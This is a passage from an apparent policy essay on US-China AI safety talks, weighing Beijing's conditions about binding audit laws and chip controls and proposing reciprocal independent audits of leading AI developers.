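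The condition is also a relevant test, because a government's treatment of its own companies might distinguish a fearful government from an ambitious one, which chip controls cannot do. Suppose a government that feared AI would pass a binding audit law with probability 0.7, and one that used safety only as a weapon against China would do so with probability 0.3. If Washington passed the law, a rival's estimate of the probability that Washington was fearful would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Beijing would still be unsure, because audits and disclosure delay development very little. Passing the law would show that Washington was willing to live under rules it wanted for others, but not that it expected a catastrophe.

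Unlike the first condition, the second requires Beijing to agree on where the line between threats and competition lies, and Beijing can withhold its agreement for as long as it likes. Some cases would be easy. A model that helps people make a pathogen is a threat, and a cheap Chinese chatbot that wins American customers is competition. Advanced chips are much harder to classify, since the same chips can train a dangerous model and a profitable one. China would surely want chip controls counted as competition, so this condition would bring into the talks the subject that Bessent had kept out.

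Beijing's behaviour suggests that even the first condition was flexible. Three weeks after the post, Chinese officials held the AI dialogue even though Congress had passed no audit law and Trump had just rejected a slowdown. Perhaps they did not consider the talks "substantive", or perhaps the post never reflected the negotiators' position.

Beijing's demand for equal rules may be a bargaining position and still rest on a sincere grievance. The best way to find out is for Washington to propose that both countries require independent audits of their leading developers, publish the results, and let experts from the other country examine the methods. China would also have to go beyond its present rules, which deal mainly with content, and its regulators admit that safety testing is incomplete. If Beijing agreed, each government would gain some evidence about the other. If it refused, or asked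 for an end to chip controls first, Washington would learn that unequal rules had not been the main obstacle.
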